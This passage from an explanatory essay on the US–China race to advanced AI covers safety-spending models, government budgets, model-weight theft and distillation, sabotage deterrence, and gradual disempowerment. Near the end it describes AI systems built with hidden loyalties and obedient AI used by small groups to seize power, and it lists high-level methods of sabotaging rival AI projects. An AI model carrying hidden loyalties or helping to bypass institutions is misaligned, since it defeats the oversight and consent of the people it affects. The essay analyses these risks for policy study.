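These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took two inputs, the 18 months and the 75 percent, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, then made the contest just strong enough for them to choose that share. The figures for the other cases, such as 69 months and 5.8 percent under the common rule, are calculated from these.

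If the starting risk is 25 percent, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, and the contest explains 44 percent of the gap on average, so the uncounted harm matters more. If the racing risk is below about 12 percent, Gan cannot reproduce the 50 percent share with a contest of any strength, because uncounted harm and impatience are enough to push the labs faster than that. In surveys, AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, although they were not asked about a race at full speed.

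The case for delay also depends on safety research making progress. If the labs learned nothing from it, slowing down would only lengthen the time people are exposed to dangerous systems, and even the common rule would not slow the labs. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when AI surpasses the best experts, perhaps because an AI still under control could help make its successors safe. If the danger continues past that point, every figure in the table leaves out part of the risk.

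### Sharing the prize, and paying for safety

If labs are racing for the prize, a smaller prize should slow them. In Gan's model, reducing the prize from half to a quarter of what the industry stands to gain cuts capability research from 50 to about 8 percent and the risk from 75 to 49 percent.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, suggest a way to do this. Every developer promises in advance to give a large part of any enormous profits to good causes. A lab that loses the race then loses less, which works like lower enmity in the basic model. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.2 ahead, so its safety level is 0.2. If the winner gives away half its profits to causes that all the labs mostly support, which they consider only a fifth as bad as a disaster, the effective enmity is

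(1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.56

and the leader's safety level rises to 0.36. The clause would take effect only if every competitor signed, so nobody would give up an advantage alone, but the winner might still break its promise.

Extra safety research also takes compute away from other uses. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether a single regulated lab should take it from customers or from capability research. If the lab takes it from customers, they get less service now, but capability arrives on schedule. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new system, but customers wait longer for better models and for the compute the lab will free up when it finishes.

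Taking the compute from capability research gives up less if customers would get less than about 64 percent of the compute after that point, or if the lab already devotes so much compute to capability research that losing some would cause little delay. Gan reports that, according to one leading lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, which favours taking the compute from capability research.

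If customers give up 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would otherwise get during the period, the risk still falls from 75 to 51 percent. The lab does best to spend more on safety early, because what it learns then protects it for longer. This result holds only if the lab keeps capability research at its planned share, whereas the racing labs in Gan's other model sped up when they had to spend more on safety.

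OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote, over four years, 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence. Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Such commitments are hard to check. A cloud provider can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but it is much harder to tell safety research from capability research, and some projects are both.

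### When rivalry pays for safety

When customers value safety, θ in the formulas of Jensen and colleagues can be zero or negative. Their example is self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were fast but unsafe. However, customers cannot reward precautions against dangers they never notice. Labs with a low θ keep spending on safety even when they are nearly level with their rivals. The advice on subsidies can then reverse, because helping the less productive lab catch up relieves the pressure on it to cut corners.

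Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can also lead to too little deployment of AI, because firms sometimes wait for a rival to take the first risk so that they can learn from its experience. They find that a race to the bottom is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar, as those of the leading AI companies may well be.

Governments may fund safety because they fear a rival. That fear can lead them to pay for protection against theft, and it has helped make the case for testing AI. The United States has a small public body for testing AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, which is part of the standards agency NIST. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress argued that funding NIST's work on testing, security and evaluation was critical to keeping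 America's "edge" in AI.

NIST makes the same argument in its budget proposal. The proposal would raise CAISI's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026 (NIST, 2026). The stated purposes of the increase are faster innovation, wider adoption of American AI abroad, and American "dominance over foreign competitors". This is good evidence that rivalry can raise a safety body's budget, but not that the money will go to safety. An office whose job includes promoting American AI may be reluctant to publish bad news about it.

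### What the American government spends, and why

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a new Manhattan Project. Rendall and colleagues quote its stated aim of "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The recommendation did not itself commit any money, and the largest recent American programme has a broader purpose.

President Trump launched that programme, the Genesis Mission, in November 2025 to use AI in science. *Scientific American* reported that it had no defined budget when he announced it. By July 2026 it had more than $5 billion in federal commitments and involved more than 15 agencies, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The order that created it called for "global technology dominance" in AI, as Skinner reports for the innovation group SSTI. Rivalry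 was therefore part of the official reason for the money, although the programme aims to speed up science rather than to win a race to superintelligence.

The military also wants its own computing infrastructure for AI. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* reports a request of $4.2 billion for fiscal year 2027, for a programme with no previous funding. All of the money would have to come through reconciliation, a special procedure for budget bills, so it should not count as spending until Congress approves it. Some requests have little to do with rivalry, such as one for $130 million for automation and AI in veterans' benefits (Government Executive, 2026).

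Rivalry has not raised every research budget. The administration's request for 2027 would cut the National Science Foundation, which has paid for decades of research behind modern AI, from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion, according to Tech Policy Press. Funding for NIST's laboratory programmes would fall from about $844 million to less than $730 million. Defence spending would rise by 42 percent to over $1.5 trillion. Rivalry can justify the older research that the government wants to cut as well as new programmes. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* argues that public science is essential to American leadership because China is rapidly expanding its own state-backed research.

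Few of these sums are comparable. The $5 billion for Genesis combines commitments from many agencies, while the figures for CAISI and the National Science Foundation are for single years. Some are requests, and others are money Congress has approved. Federal Budget IQ reports that Congress provided at least $55 million for NIST's work on AI for fiscal year 2026, including up to $10 million for CAISI.

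CAISI's budget is most comparable to the Department of War's part of Genesis, since both have figures for the same two years. The department plans to commit over $200 million in 2026 and over $1.3 billion in 2027. If Congress approves the increase for CAISI, CAISI's funding will grow to about two and a half times its 2026 level, but its share of the two budgets combined will fall from about 5 percent to 2 percent. The comparison is rough, because CAISI does more than safety work and the department's money includes a computing centre for biosecurity, which may make people safer.

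## Secrecy, theft and sabotage

A government that backs an AI project wants to keep the work from rivals and to protect the country from attack and domination. Secrecy can make the country less safe. If the United States moved its best researchers to a guarded site and stopped publishing results, China would find their work harder to steal but would also know less about it. China might then assume the worst and try to stop them.

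Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*, argue that the belief motivating the race also makes it self-defeating. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, China has good reason to treat an American project as a threat to its survival, and might attack the data centres, chip factories and laboratories behind it. Strong laboratory security would not remove that motive, and weak security would let the technology spread to whoever is best at stealing it.

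### What a thief can take

Model weights are the most valuable target for theft, but a thief would still need chips to run them, and 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China. A stolen model could therefore do less total work in China than in the United States, although each copy would be just as capable.

Methods are also worth stealing, since better ones get more out of the same chips. They are harder to protect than weights, which are large files stored on particular machines, because a researcher may be able to remember a training method and take it to a new job.

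A company that can steal neither can still learn from a model's answers. In distillation, it puts many questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the replies. Developers often do this legitimately. But in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI, three American agencies responsible for electronic intelligence, cybersecurity and federal policing, accused six Chinese companies of doing it without permission: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said that the companies had taken billions of tokens (short pieces of text) in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew.

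American companies restrict access to their models by country, but the restrictions have not worked well. The NSA, CISA and the FBI describe a grey market of proxies, or "transfer stations", that gets around them. The Chinese companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another route when an American company blocked one. They tried to extract the models' step-by-step reasoning as well as their answers. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reported a flaw at OpenAI that let security researchers move such reasoning from one model to another, which might have made copying even cheaper.

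The agencies say this copying is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. The accusation comes from one side of the rivalry and is probably too strong. 80,000 Hours, which also thinks that Chinese AI relies heavily on American help, credits DeepSeek with a real breakthrough in getting more out of fewer chips. A model trained on another model's answers also tends to stay behind it, so copying is more likely to help a rival keep up than take the lead.

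### How theft changes the race

In the basic model with public information, a theft that narrows the capability gap makes the leader less careful. If enmity is 0.5 and the gap shrinks from 0.2 to 0.05, the leader's safety level (the gap divided by enmity) falls from 0.4 to 0.1, and the risk of disaster rises from 60 to 90 percent. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage warns that other states could also use stolen AI more recklessly than the company that built it.

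Theft also makes speed less useful. A company that gives up a month of safety work to finish a month early gains nothing over a rival that copies the result in the same week. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* (2026) makes the same criticism of American policy, which treats speed as the best defence against China, arguing that without better protection against spies, faster development only produces more to steal.

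Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that China might be content to let the United States reach advanced AI first, then copy it and put it to better use. A government with that plan has little reason to bomb American laboratories, because that would destroy what it hopes to steal. If the United States made theft impossible, China would lose its easiest way of keeping up and might find an attack more attractive. This risk doesn't justify leaving the weights unguarded, but a government that tightens security should expect its rival to reconsider its other options.

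### What protection costs

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the think tank RAND, grades a developer's defences on five levels according to the attackers they could stop, from amateurs to the most capable states making a theft their top priority. According to Brundage's summary of the findings, the leading companies were years away from reliably stopping sophisticated state attackers, although they expected to build extremely capable systems within months or years. A hacker had reportedly breached OpenAI in 2023. In May 2025 Anthropic said it could now stop sophisticated non-state attackers, but this claim did not cover state attackers, who matter most in a race between states.

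Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and had earlier worked at OpenAI, told an interviewer that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were inside both companies. This is one person's estimate, and he identified no spies. His account of hiring deserves more weight because he has first-hand experience of both companies. According to NDTV, he said that AI companies do very little vetting compared with defence contractors, which face strict background checks and limits on employing foreigners. He wants similar rules for AI.

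Such rules would slow the work. More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their undergraduate degrees in China, according to 80,000 Hours, so an American laboratory that excluded Chinese nationals would lose many of the people it most wants. Other precautions, such as letting staff see only their own part of a project, make it harder for colleagues to help each other.

Suppose precautions would shorten a country's seven-month lead by one month, and theft of its model would erase the lead entirely. If the precautions work perfectly, the country keeps a six-month lead. Without them, its expected lead is seven months multiplied by the chance that nobody steals the model. The precautions are worth the delay if the chance of theft without them is more than one in seven, or about 14 percent. If Coxon's estimate is anywhere near right, the risk easily justifies a one-month delay.

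A company that improved its security alone would be delayed while its rivals were not, so it has the same reason to neglect security as to neglect safety. Brundage notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies in 2025 that allowed them to relax their safeguards if others did.

He thinks the United States and China might agree on minimum security standards for the world's five to ten most capable AI projects. Each would sometimes like to break into the other's systems, but neither wants terrorists or smaller states to steal the most powerful AI. Similarly, each would prefer that the other keep its nuclear weapons under firm control. Stopping the best attackers may also require new chip designs that scientists around the world have tried to break. If so, neither country will have good security unless the other does too.

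### What secrecy hides

A government that hides its methods will probably hide its safety findings too. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, so officials will be reluctant to publish it. Katzke and Futerman argue that a secret military programme would prevent the open research and broad collaboration needed to solve a hard technical problem. Each country might then have to discover the same danger for itself, perhaps by causing an accident.

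Secrecy also makes promises hard to check. States can count missile silos by satellite, but Sarah Kreps points out that progress in AI lies in data, code and private computing clusters, where outsiders cannot easily see it. A state that reveals its own progress while its rival stays silent may put itself at a disadvantage, so neither wants to disclose first.

In a comment on Tomasik's essay, the economist James Miller quoted several scenarios from his book *Singularity Rising*, each written as an American president's order to the country's generals. In one, the United States and China each have a small programme to build a "seed AI", an AI that can improve itself. The Chinese programme has only twenty software engineers, so the president doubts that the CIA can get anyone inside. Chinese spies will probably fail to get into the American programme for the same reason.

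The president considers letting each country monitor the other, but realises that each would cheat by setting up a fake programme for the other to watch and continuing the real one in secret. The president concludes, "Since we can't monitor the Chinese and they can't monitor us ..."

The president in Miller's story hurries because China might be close to success, though nobody has learned that it is close or that it is careless about safety. In some of the race models, such ignorance makes competitors more careful. But Miller's president would have to explain a defeat to the country, and would find it hard to justify having waited.

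The twenty engineers are the most dated part of the story. To be convincing, a fake project would now need its own data centre, chips and electricity, although Miller's problem could return if small teams become able to build advanced AI on ordinary hardware.

Two of his other scenarios show that being visible is dangerous too. In one, the Chinese programme is large enough for American spies to find and is a few months from finishing first, so the president orders the generals to bomb it. The American team works in submarines that China cannot detect. The president plans to promise the Chinese that if they do not strike back, they will be treated very well after the American AI arrives.

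In the other, American experts give a Chinese AI a 20 percent chance of wiping out humanity. The Chinese premier denies that the programme exists and nobody can find it, so the president orders an attack with a thousand hydrogen bombs to kill almost everyone in China. The president expects China to retaliate with nuclear and biological weapons, which would eventually kill everyone else unless a friendly American AI repaired the damage. The president is 90 percent confident that the United States can build one within 15 years.

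Even on these figures, the war does little good, since it kills over a billion people to reduce the chance of extinction from 20 percent to around 10 percent, and only if the American AI is certain to be friendly. The 20 percent estimate comes from spies who could not locate the programme. The president also admits to being willing to lie about the danger to win the race, which gives the premier good reason not to believe the warning. Miller's scenario is extreme, but governments do make decisions based on intelligence this poor.

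### A locked-down government project

Aschenbrenner thinks that private companies cannot handle these dangers. In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will have some form of project to build human-level AI. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. The government could work with the laboratories without owning them, as the Pentagon does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and companies could develop civilian uses freely after the most dangerous period.

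His case begins with theft, because he thinks no private company could protect its model weights if China's intelligence service made stealing them its top priority. In his view, only a government could impose extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on researchers' freedom to leave, and defend the data centres from attack. He sees little point in American safety work without that protection, because the world would then depend on how careful the thieves were.

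He also does not want a chief executive or the board of a charity to control a superintelligence, which he expects to be the most powerful weapon in existence, at least at first. Governments already control nuclear weapons through laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders. He says AI companies' special arrangements for governing themselves failed the first time they were tested.

A single project could use part of its lead to work on safety. Competing laboratories can do that only if they all slow down together. Aschenbrenner imagines a moment when safety tests give unclear results and a three-month delay would help, but intelligence agencies report that China has stolen the weights and started its own intelligence explosion. He is not confident that officials would handle this well, but he thinks start-ups would do worse.

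The coordination argument is strong, because merging the American companies would end the race between them. But a merger would also turn a contest among companies into one between governments, and the extra enmity could cancel the benefit of having fewer competitors, as it could when blocs form.

Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a prediction that a government project to build advanced AI is inevitable, whether or not it is good. The history of other technologies gives reason to doubt this. Armies depend on steel, electricity, jet engines and computers, but governments mostly buy these from private industry. They keep secret only the last few steps that turn ordinary parts into a weapon. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because governments also control most of what goes into them. If advanced AI turns out to be more like electricity, a government can guard its military uses and leave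 the rest to companies. Aschenbrenner's best answer is that a powerful general model needs few further steps to become a weapon, so whoever steals it has most of the weapon. By late 2026 companies still ran the leading American projects, but the deadline for his prediction had not yet passed.

The project is also unlikely to stay hidden. Katzke and Futerman expect rivals to notice its electricity use and the disappearance of well-known researchers from public life. Even the Manhattan Project, with wartime secrecy, leaked to Soviet spies. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) picture a compound in the American desert that is easy to see by satellite and easy to attack, where many of the best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. They think China would act before it was finished. Aschenbrenner himself accepts part of the objection, since he says the project's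 data centres would need protection from sabotage and outright attack.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors think the ease of sabotaging AI projects could keep the peace. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war, and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. In their view, a state that races towards superintelligence endangers every other state if it loses control of the system, and may be able to dominate them if it keeps control, so its rivals have reason to stop it. A state that understands this will not try for a monopoly, because it expects its rivals to wreck the attempt.

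A state that wanted to stop a rival could start quietly and do more if that failed:

1. Spy on the developer's messages, phones and buildings.
2. Steal the weights, secretly spoil a training run, or make chips fail more often.
3. Delete code, or openly use cyberattacks to disable data centres and their power supply.
4. Attack data centres or power plants physically.
5. Attack many data centres at once, or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

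Training runs often go wrong without any interference, so the victim of secret sabotage may blame its own engineers. Hendrycks and colleagues think cyberattacks would usually be enough to sabotage a rival's AI project, and want states to get better at them so that they don't have to use missiles.

The arrangement requires each side to see enough of the other's work to recognise a dangerous project. Each must also know what would provoke an attack, believe that the other side is ready to carry one out, and remain vulnerable to it. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences by treaty, and Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar understanding that nobody will build fortified data centres. They think a bunker would be a bad investment anyway, because it would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary data centre, the project could cost several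 hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in.

They also recommend putting data centres far from cities, keeping AI chips away from terrorists and rogue states, and using inspections to distinguish a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary commercial service. They intend the standoff to give states time and a reason to agree on better ways of checking each other, and do not expect it to last for decades.

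States can probably sabotage each other's projects, but it is much less clear that the threat of sabotage would restrain them. A threat deters only those who know about it, and secret sabotage works best when the victim never finds out. A developer that blames a failed training run on a software bug will start again.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weak because an attacker may have less to lose. A nuclear attack invites the attacker's own destruction, so governments do not launch one on the chance that it might work. Mueller notes that some attacks on AI would be very cheap, and a state has little reason to hold back from these even if they will probably fail. Threatening to sabotage the attacker's AI in return may not discourage it, because a state that is losing the race might welcome damage to both projects. Mueller and two colleagues have compared this to giving up a rook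 to take the opponent's queen. The result could be constant sabotage rather than a standoff, with each side unsure which of its failures the other had caused.

A government may also struggle to decide when to attack. AI may take over AI research gradually, in data centres that also serve ordinary customers, with no obvious moment when a project becomes intolerable. Mueller warns that if a government announces an exact limit, its rival can safely go right up to it, but the rival may cross a vague limit by accident.

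Two of the plan's aims also conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to protect model weights from terrorists, but their deterrent depends on rival states being able to infiltrate the same companies. A spy who steals a dangerous model spreads it without stopping it. Tampering with the training of a potentially very powerful model might also make it behave dangerously instead of just performing poorly.

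Mueller divides the ways to discourage an attack into protection, threats of retaliation, and reassurance. Protection costs money in advance and has to cover many targets, including people. Retaliation requires knowing who attacked, which is easy after a missile strike but much harder after a cyberattack or an unexplained fire. Reassurance means making peace more attractive than an attack, for example by sharing technology, and it matters most when a government is desperate. Japan's leaders went to war with the United States in 1941 because the alternatives seemed worse, and Chinese leaders who expected to lose the AI race permanently might reason the same way.

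### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Hendrycks and colleagues think nuclear weapons might not protect the country that loses the AI race. That would give China more reason to attack an American project, and the United States more reason to rush one. AI could reveal submarines by making the ocean "transparent", find every mobile missile launcher, or design a defence that shoots down whatever the enemy fires. They think sole possession of superintelligence might make a country as overwhelming to its rivals as the Spanish conquistadors were to the Aztecs. They also describe a lesser advantage, in which AI cyberweapons or drones let a state subdue its adversaries without neutralising their nuclear deterrent.

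James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even superintelligence is unlikely to overturn nuclear deterrence. To do so, it would have to enable either a first strike that destroys all of the enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

A disarming first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps must go right, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation. If it had 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9 percent of the time, the chance that they all worked would be about 37 percent. An attacker could improve the odds by aiming several weapons at each target, but the defender could respond with decoys. The defender also needs only a few surviving weapons to destroy some of the attacker's cities.

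A perfect defence faces similar difficulties. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and even a superintelligence could not predict a direction of attack that a general chose by tossing a coin. A country could also smuggle bombs into its rival's cities, much as drug gangs get their goods across borders, or hide them on the seabed. Russia is already developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, a country could put its missile submarines in a large lake at home.

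Fearon uses North Korea to show what nuclear weapons can do. It has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but the United States, with thousands more nuclear warheads, cannot safely invade it or force it to give up its own. He concludes that economic growth from AI, however fast, would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival. His main exception is an AI that could control the minds of enemy leaders, which he thinks would create worse problems than the loss of nuclear deterrence.

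Fearon expects defenders to respond to each new threat, but Shulman and Armstrong feared an intelligence explosion so fast that a rival would fall many generations behind before it could respond. Fearon replies that people must still turn a brilliant design into factories, weapons and trained units, which involves thousands of decisions and many disagreements. This is convincing if the lead lasts a few months, but less so if it lasts for years or if AI can both design the weapons and run the factories.

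Safety from invasion is also a modest goal. North Korea's government is hard to overthrow, but it has little influence on the rest of the world, and China's leaders would not be satisfied with that position. They might fight to avoid it even if they were sure nobody could conquer them.

If Fearon is right, a race to superintelligence offers a smaller prize than its supporters think, and a preventive war would be a terrible mistake, but a government could still start one. Leaders would need to be almost certain of success before launching a disarming strike, but the fear that a rival would soon be able to launch one might be enough to make them attack its laboratory. Such fears have influenced governments before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Even the countermeasures that Fearon relies on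 could be dangerous, since war could start in many more ways if rivals hid nuclear bombs in each other's cities.

### Whether a faster race would be more stable

Kreps draws a different conclusion from the danger of mistaken fears. When one state tries to make itself safer, others cannot always tell whether it is preparing to defend itself or to attack, so they arm in response. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Kreps thinks uncertainty about rivals' AI makes it worse, so she wants the uncertain period to be short. Governments might then use the AI itself to predict how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, and if both sides relied on similar forecasts, they would be less likely to misread each other.

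Her argument depends on openness as much as on speed. She assumes that governments can see roughly how capable each other's systems are, for example from published tests and the size of data centres. She admits that China might prefer secrecy, and that a country that opened up alone could suffer for it. In Miller's story of the two small programmes, both sides hurry but can't see each other's progress, and hurrying does not reduce their fear.

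She also expects human-level AI to take another 15 to 30 years, which would leave a long period of uncertainty that hurrying could shorten. In the same collection, Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, hurrying would remove little uncertainty because the period would already be short.

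Kreps's historical example is a problem for her case. She attributes the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba to deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1962. But the United States had the bomb in 1945 and the Soviet Union had it by 1949, so the uncertainty continued for years after both countries had it, and the most dangerous crisis, over Cuba, came at the end.

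## How advanced AI could make the winner's institutions obsolete

Even if the United States wins the race, nobody attacks it, and its AI does what its makers intended, the government, army and company behind the project could still lose their power, or even their purpose.

### The argument step by step

1. An institution lasts because it does something that people need, such as defending them or settling their disputes.
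2. Its leaders depend on the people who do the work and provide the money, so they have to offer those people something in return.
3. Advanced AI can do the work, and the wealth it creates can replace the money.
4. People may then stop needing the institution, or its leaders may stop needing its members. It can lose its function or its power even if the AI is safe.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways in which people keep governments and economies working for them. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other is that governments and economies cannot run without people's work. No society has ever lacked this second protection, so its importance is hard to see.

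States that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had good reason to build schools and extend political rights. According to Kulveit and colleagues, this need helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies, about two generations after their autocratic governments began investing in education. States that live on oil revenue, called rentier states, depend less on their citizens and can often ignore them.

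Suppose a government gets 80 percent of its revenue from taxing what people earn and spend. A policy that makes people a tenth poorer would cost it 8 percent of its revenue. If taxes on AI profits grew until people supplied only 5 percent of its revenue, the same policy would cost it 0.5 percent. The government would then have little financial reason to avoid the policy, though it might still do so out of decency or fear of losing an election.

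### Armies, legislatures and ruling parties

Soldiers have power over a government because it depends on them for protection. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government cannot badly mistreat its security forces, or the people it recruits them from, because the forces could overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Soldiers can also refuse orders. If AI watched the population, planned operations and controlled the weapons, far fewer refusals would matter. Generals would lose power too, because their power comes from the thousands of people who follow their orders. If the AI took its orders directly from the president, generals could no longer block an operation by withholding their troops.

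The army would probably keep its legal right to use force, its budget and its ceremonies. It might also keep more people than one would expect from this argument, because robotics is behind software and drones would still need human mechanics. Those mechanics would have some of the leverage that infantry have now.

A legislature could keep voting long after it had stopped making most of the real decisions. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians asking AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. Members would then be choosing between options they could not assess themselves. A committee can question a human official about a decision, but it might need a second AI to explain the first one's reasoning. The legislature would keep its legal authority and electoral legitimacy, but its control over taxes would give it less power over the government if the government's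 own AI could earn the money it needed.

Civil servants decide how a general rule applies to a particular family or business, and sometimes soften a harsh rule or delay a foolish one. An AI could apply the rules faster and more consistently, and would not take bribes. If it replaced most civil servants, the few who remained would mostly supervise it and sign its decisions.

A ruling party is useful to an autocrat because he cannot govern alone. Its members carry out his orders, report on events in the provinces and keep an eye on each other. In return they get jobs, privileges and some influence over policy. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its secret police. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI officials, if the ruler can control them, do not build their own power bases or challenge authority out of conviction. That makes AI attractive to the leader but dangerous to party members,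 whom he may no longer need. The party might keep its ideology and its congresses, and it might keep its role in choosing a successor, because the leader will still die eventually.

### The company that built the AI

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes how AI might replace a large company's staff, starting with the most junior. In its example, an AI released in 2030 does any task 20 percent faster and 10 percent better than the company's junior employees. It costs $10,000 a year to do one employee's work, a saving of at least 80 percent. The company first hires fewer juniors, which is less painful than firing people, and then stops hiring them. Better systems later replace the remaining juniors and their managers, until only the top executives are left. Finally, the board may find that the AI runs the company better than the executives do.

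Drago and Laine acknowledge that the last stage is the most speculative. Executives may stay ahead of AI for years in long-range planning, taste and local knowledge. They also decide who gets replaced, and are unlikely to replace themselves first. But an AI company could reach the earlier stages sooner than most companies, because it gets the best systems first and much of its work is writing software.

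The winning company's employees would lose the power to influence it by threatening to leave. OpenAI's staff used that power in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman. Most of them threatened to leave, and he was back in charge within days. A company whose AI did the research could ignore such a threat, whether the staff were defending their boss or objecting to a dangerous product.

Shareholders could still own a company that employed nobody, but ownership is a legal claim, which has value only while courts and police enforce it. Even a company with the most powerful AI in the world would therefore depend on the state, unless the AI could overpower the state, in which case the company would itself be something like a government.

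These losses could happen in three ways. A friendly AI may act for everyone, leaving the winner with no special authority. A few people may use an obedient AI to bypass everyone else in the institution. Or competition may lead the institution to gradually hand over its work to AI, without anyone trying to seize power.

### A friendly AI that acts for everyone

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed an aim for friendly AI that favours neither its programmers nor their country. The AI would work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would then act where those wishes agreed.

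He explained the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B, so giving Fred box A respects his decision but doesn't give him what he wants. What Fred would want from a superintelligence is much harder to work out, because he would have to learn a great deal and might change his moral views as he learned.

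As Yudkowsky first described it, the AI would consider how strong and clear people's wishes were as well as how many people held them. A strong, clear wish held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 percent. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Before publishing, he decided that such rules might belong to a later stage, because they could make it too hard for humankind to correct the programmers' first attempt.

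One of his aims was to give people no motive to fight over the design. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers skilled enough to build a friendly AI and wise enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give an American atheist building one. The atheist would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an, so they look for advice that both sides could accept, which is to include everyone and work out what people would want if they were wiser. Both can accept this because the programmers expect wiser people to turn to Islam and the atheist expects the opposite.

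American and Chinese leaders could reason the same way. If both governments planned to build this kind of AI and trusted each other to do it, neither would lose much by coming second, and their enmity would be close to zero. Yudkowsky did not think the argument would persuade someone who simply wanted to own the world. He also said he did not know whether more cautious projects would still find something to fight over.

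The winner would have to give up its special position. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's people, so their wishes would be a small part of what the AI considered, and Congress and the Pentagon would have no extra say. Yudkowsky meant the AI to begin by finding out what arrangement people wanted, which might be a new constitution, a new way of making laws or no such AI at all. People might choose to keep their present governments even if nobody needed them any more. An institution could therefore lose its power in this case without anyone else being worse off.

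Nobody knows how to build such AI. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes it as an aim only for people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated goals. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* adds that human values may not converge however much people learn. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to stop safely if humankind's wishes were too chaotic to work out. The old institutions would then remain, but a less scrupulous rival could keep developing its own AI. The programmers would also keep some power, whatever they intended, because they would choose how the AI worked out people's wishes.

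### A small group with an obedient AI

An AI that does what its operators say could be very dangerous to the institution that owns it, even though some would call it safe. In a 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar pointed out that seizing power has always taken the cooperation of many people, and described three ways AI could remove that need. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI loyal to him personally. A developer could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the army later adopted. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it for planning, persuasion and hacking.

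If AI did most of the work in a plot, fewer people would be in a position to stop it. Suppose a plot needs 100 people, each with an independent 5 percent chance of refusing or reporting it. The chance that all 100 go along with it is 0.6 percent. If AI reduced the number needed to five, the chance would be 77 percent. These figures are only illustrative, because real conspirators influence each other.

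Davidson and his co-authors wanted developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, to let outsiders check it for hidden loyalties, and to give several bodies access to the strongest systems. A race makes some of this harder. Limiting a project to a few hundred vetted researchers may protect the model weights from China, but it leaves fewer people who might notice a hidden loyalty.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if an AI is strong enough to defeat China's armed forces, whoever controls it can probably defeat America's own institutions too. That might be a company, the head of the project or part of the national security establishment. Democracy would then depend on the goodwill and competence of a handful of people. On this argument, the danger of concentrated power weakens the usual American case for racing, which is that the United States must reach superintelligence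 first to save liberal democracy from authoritarian rule.

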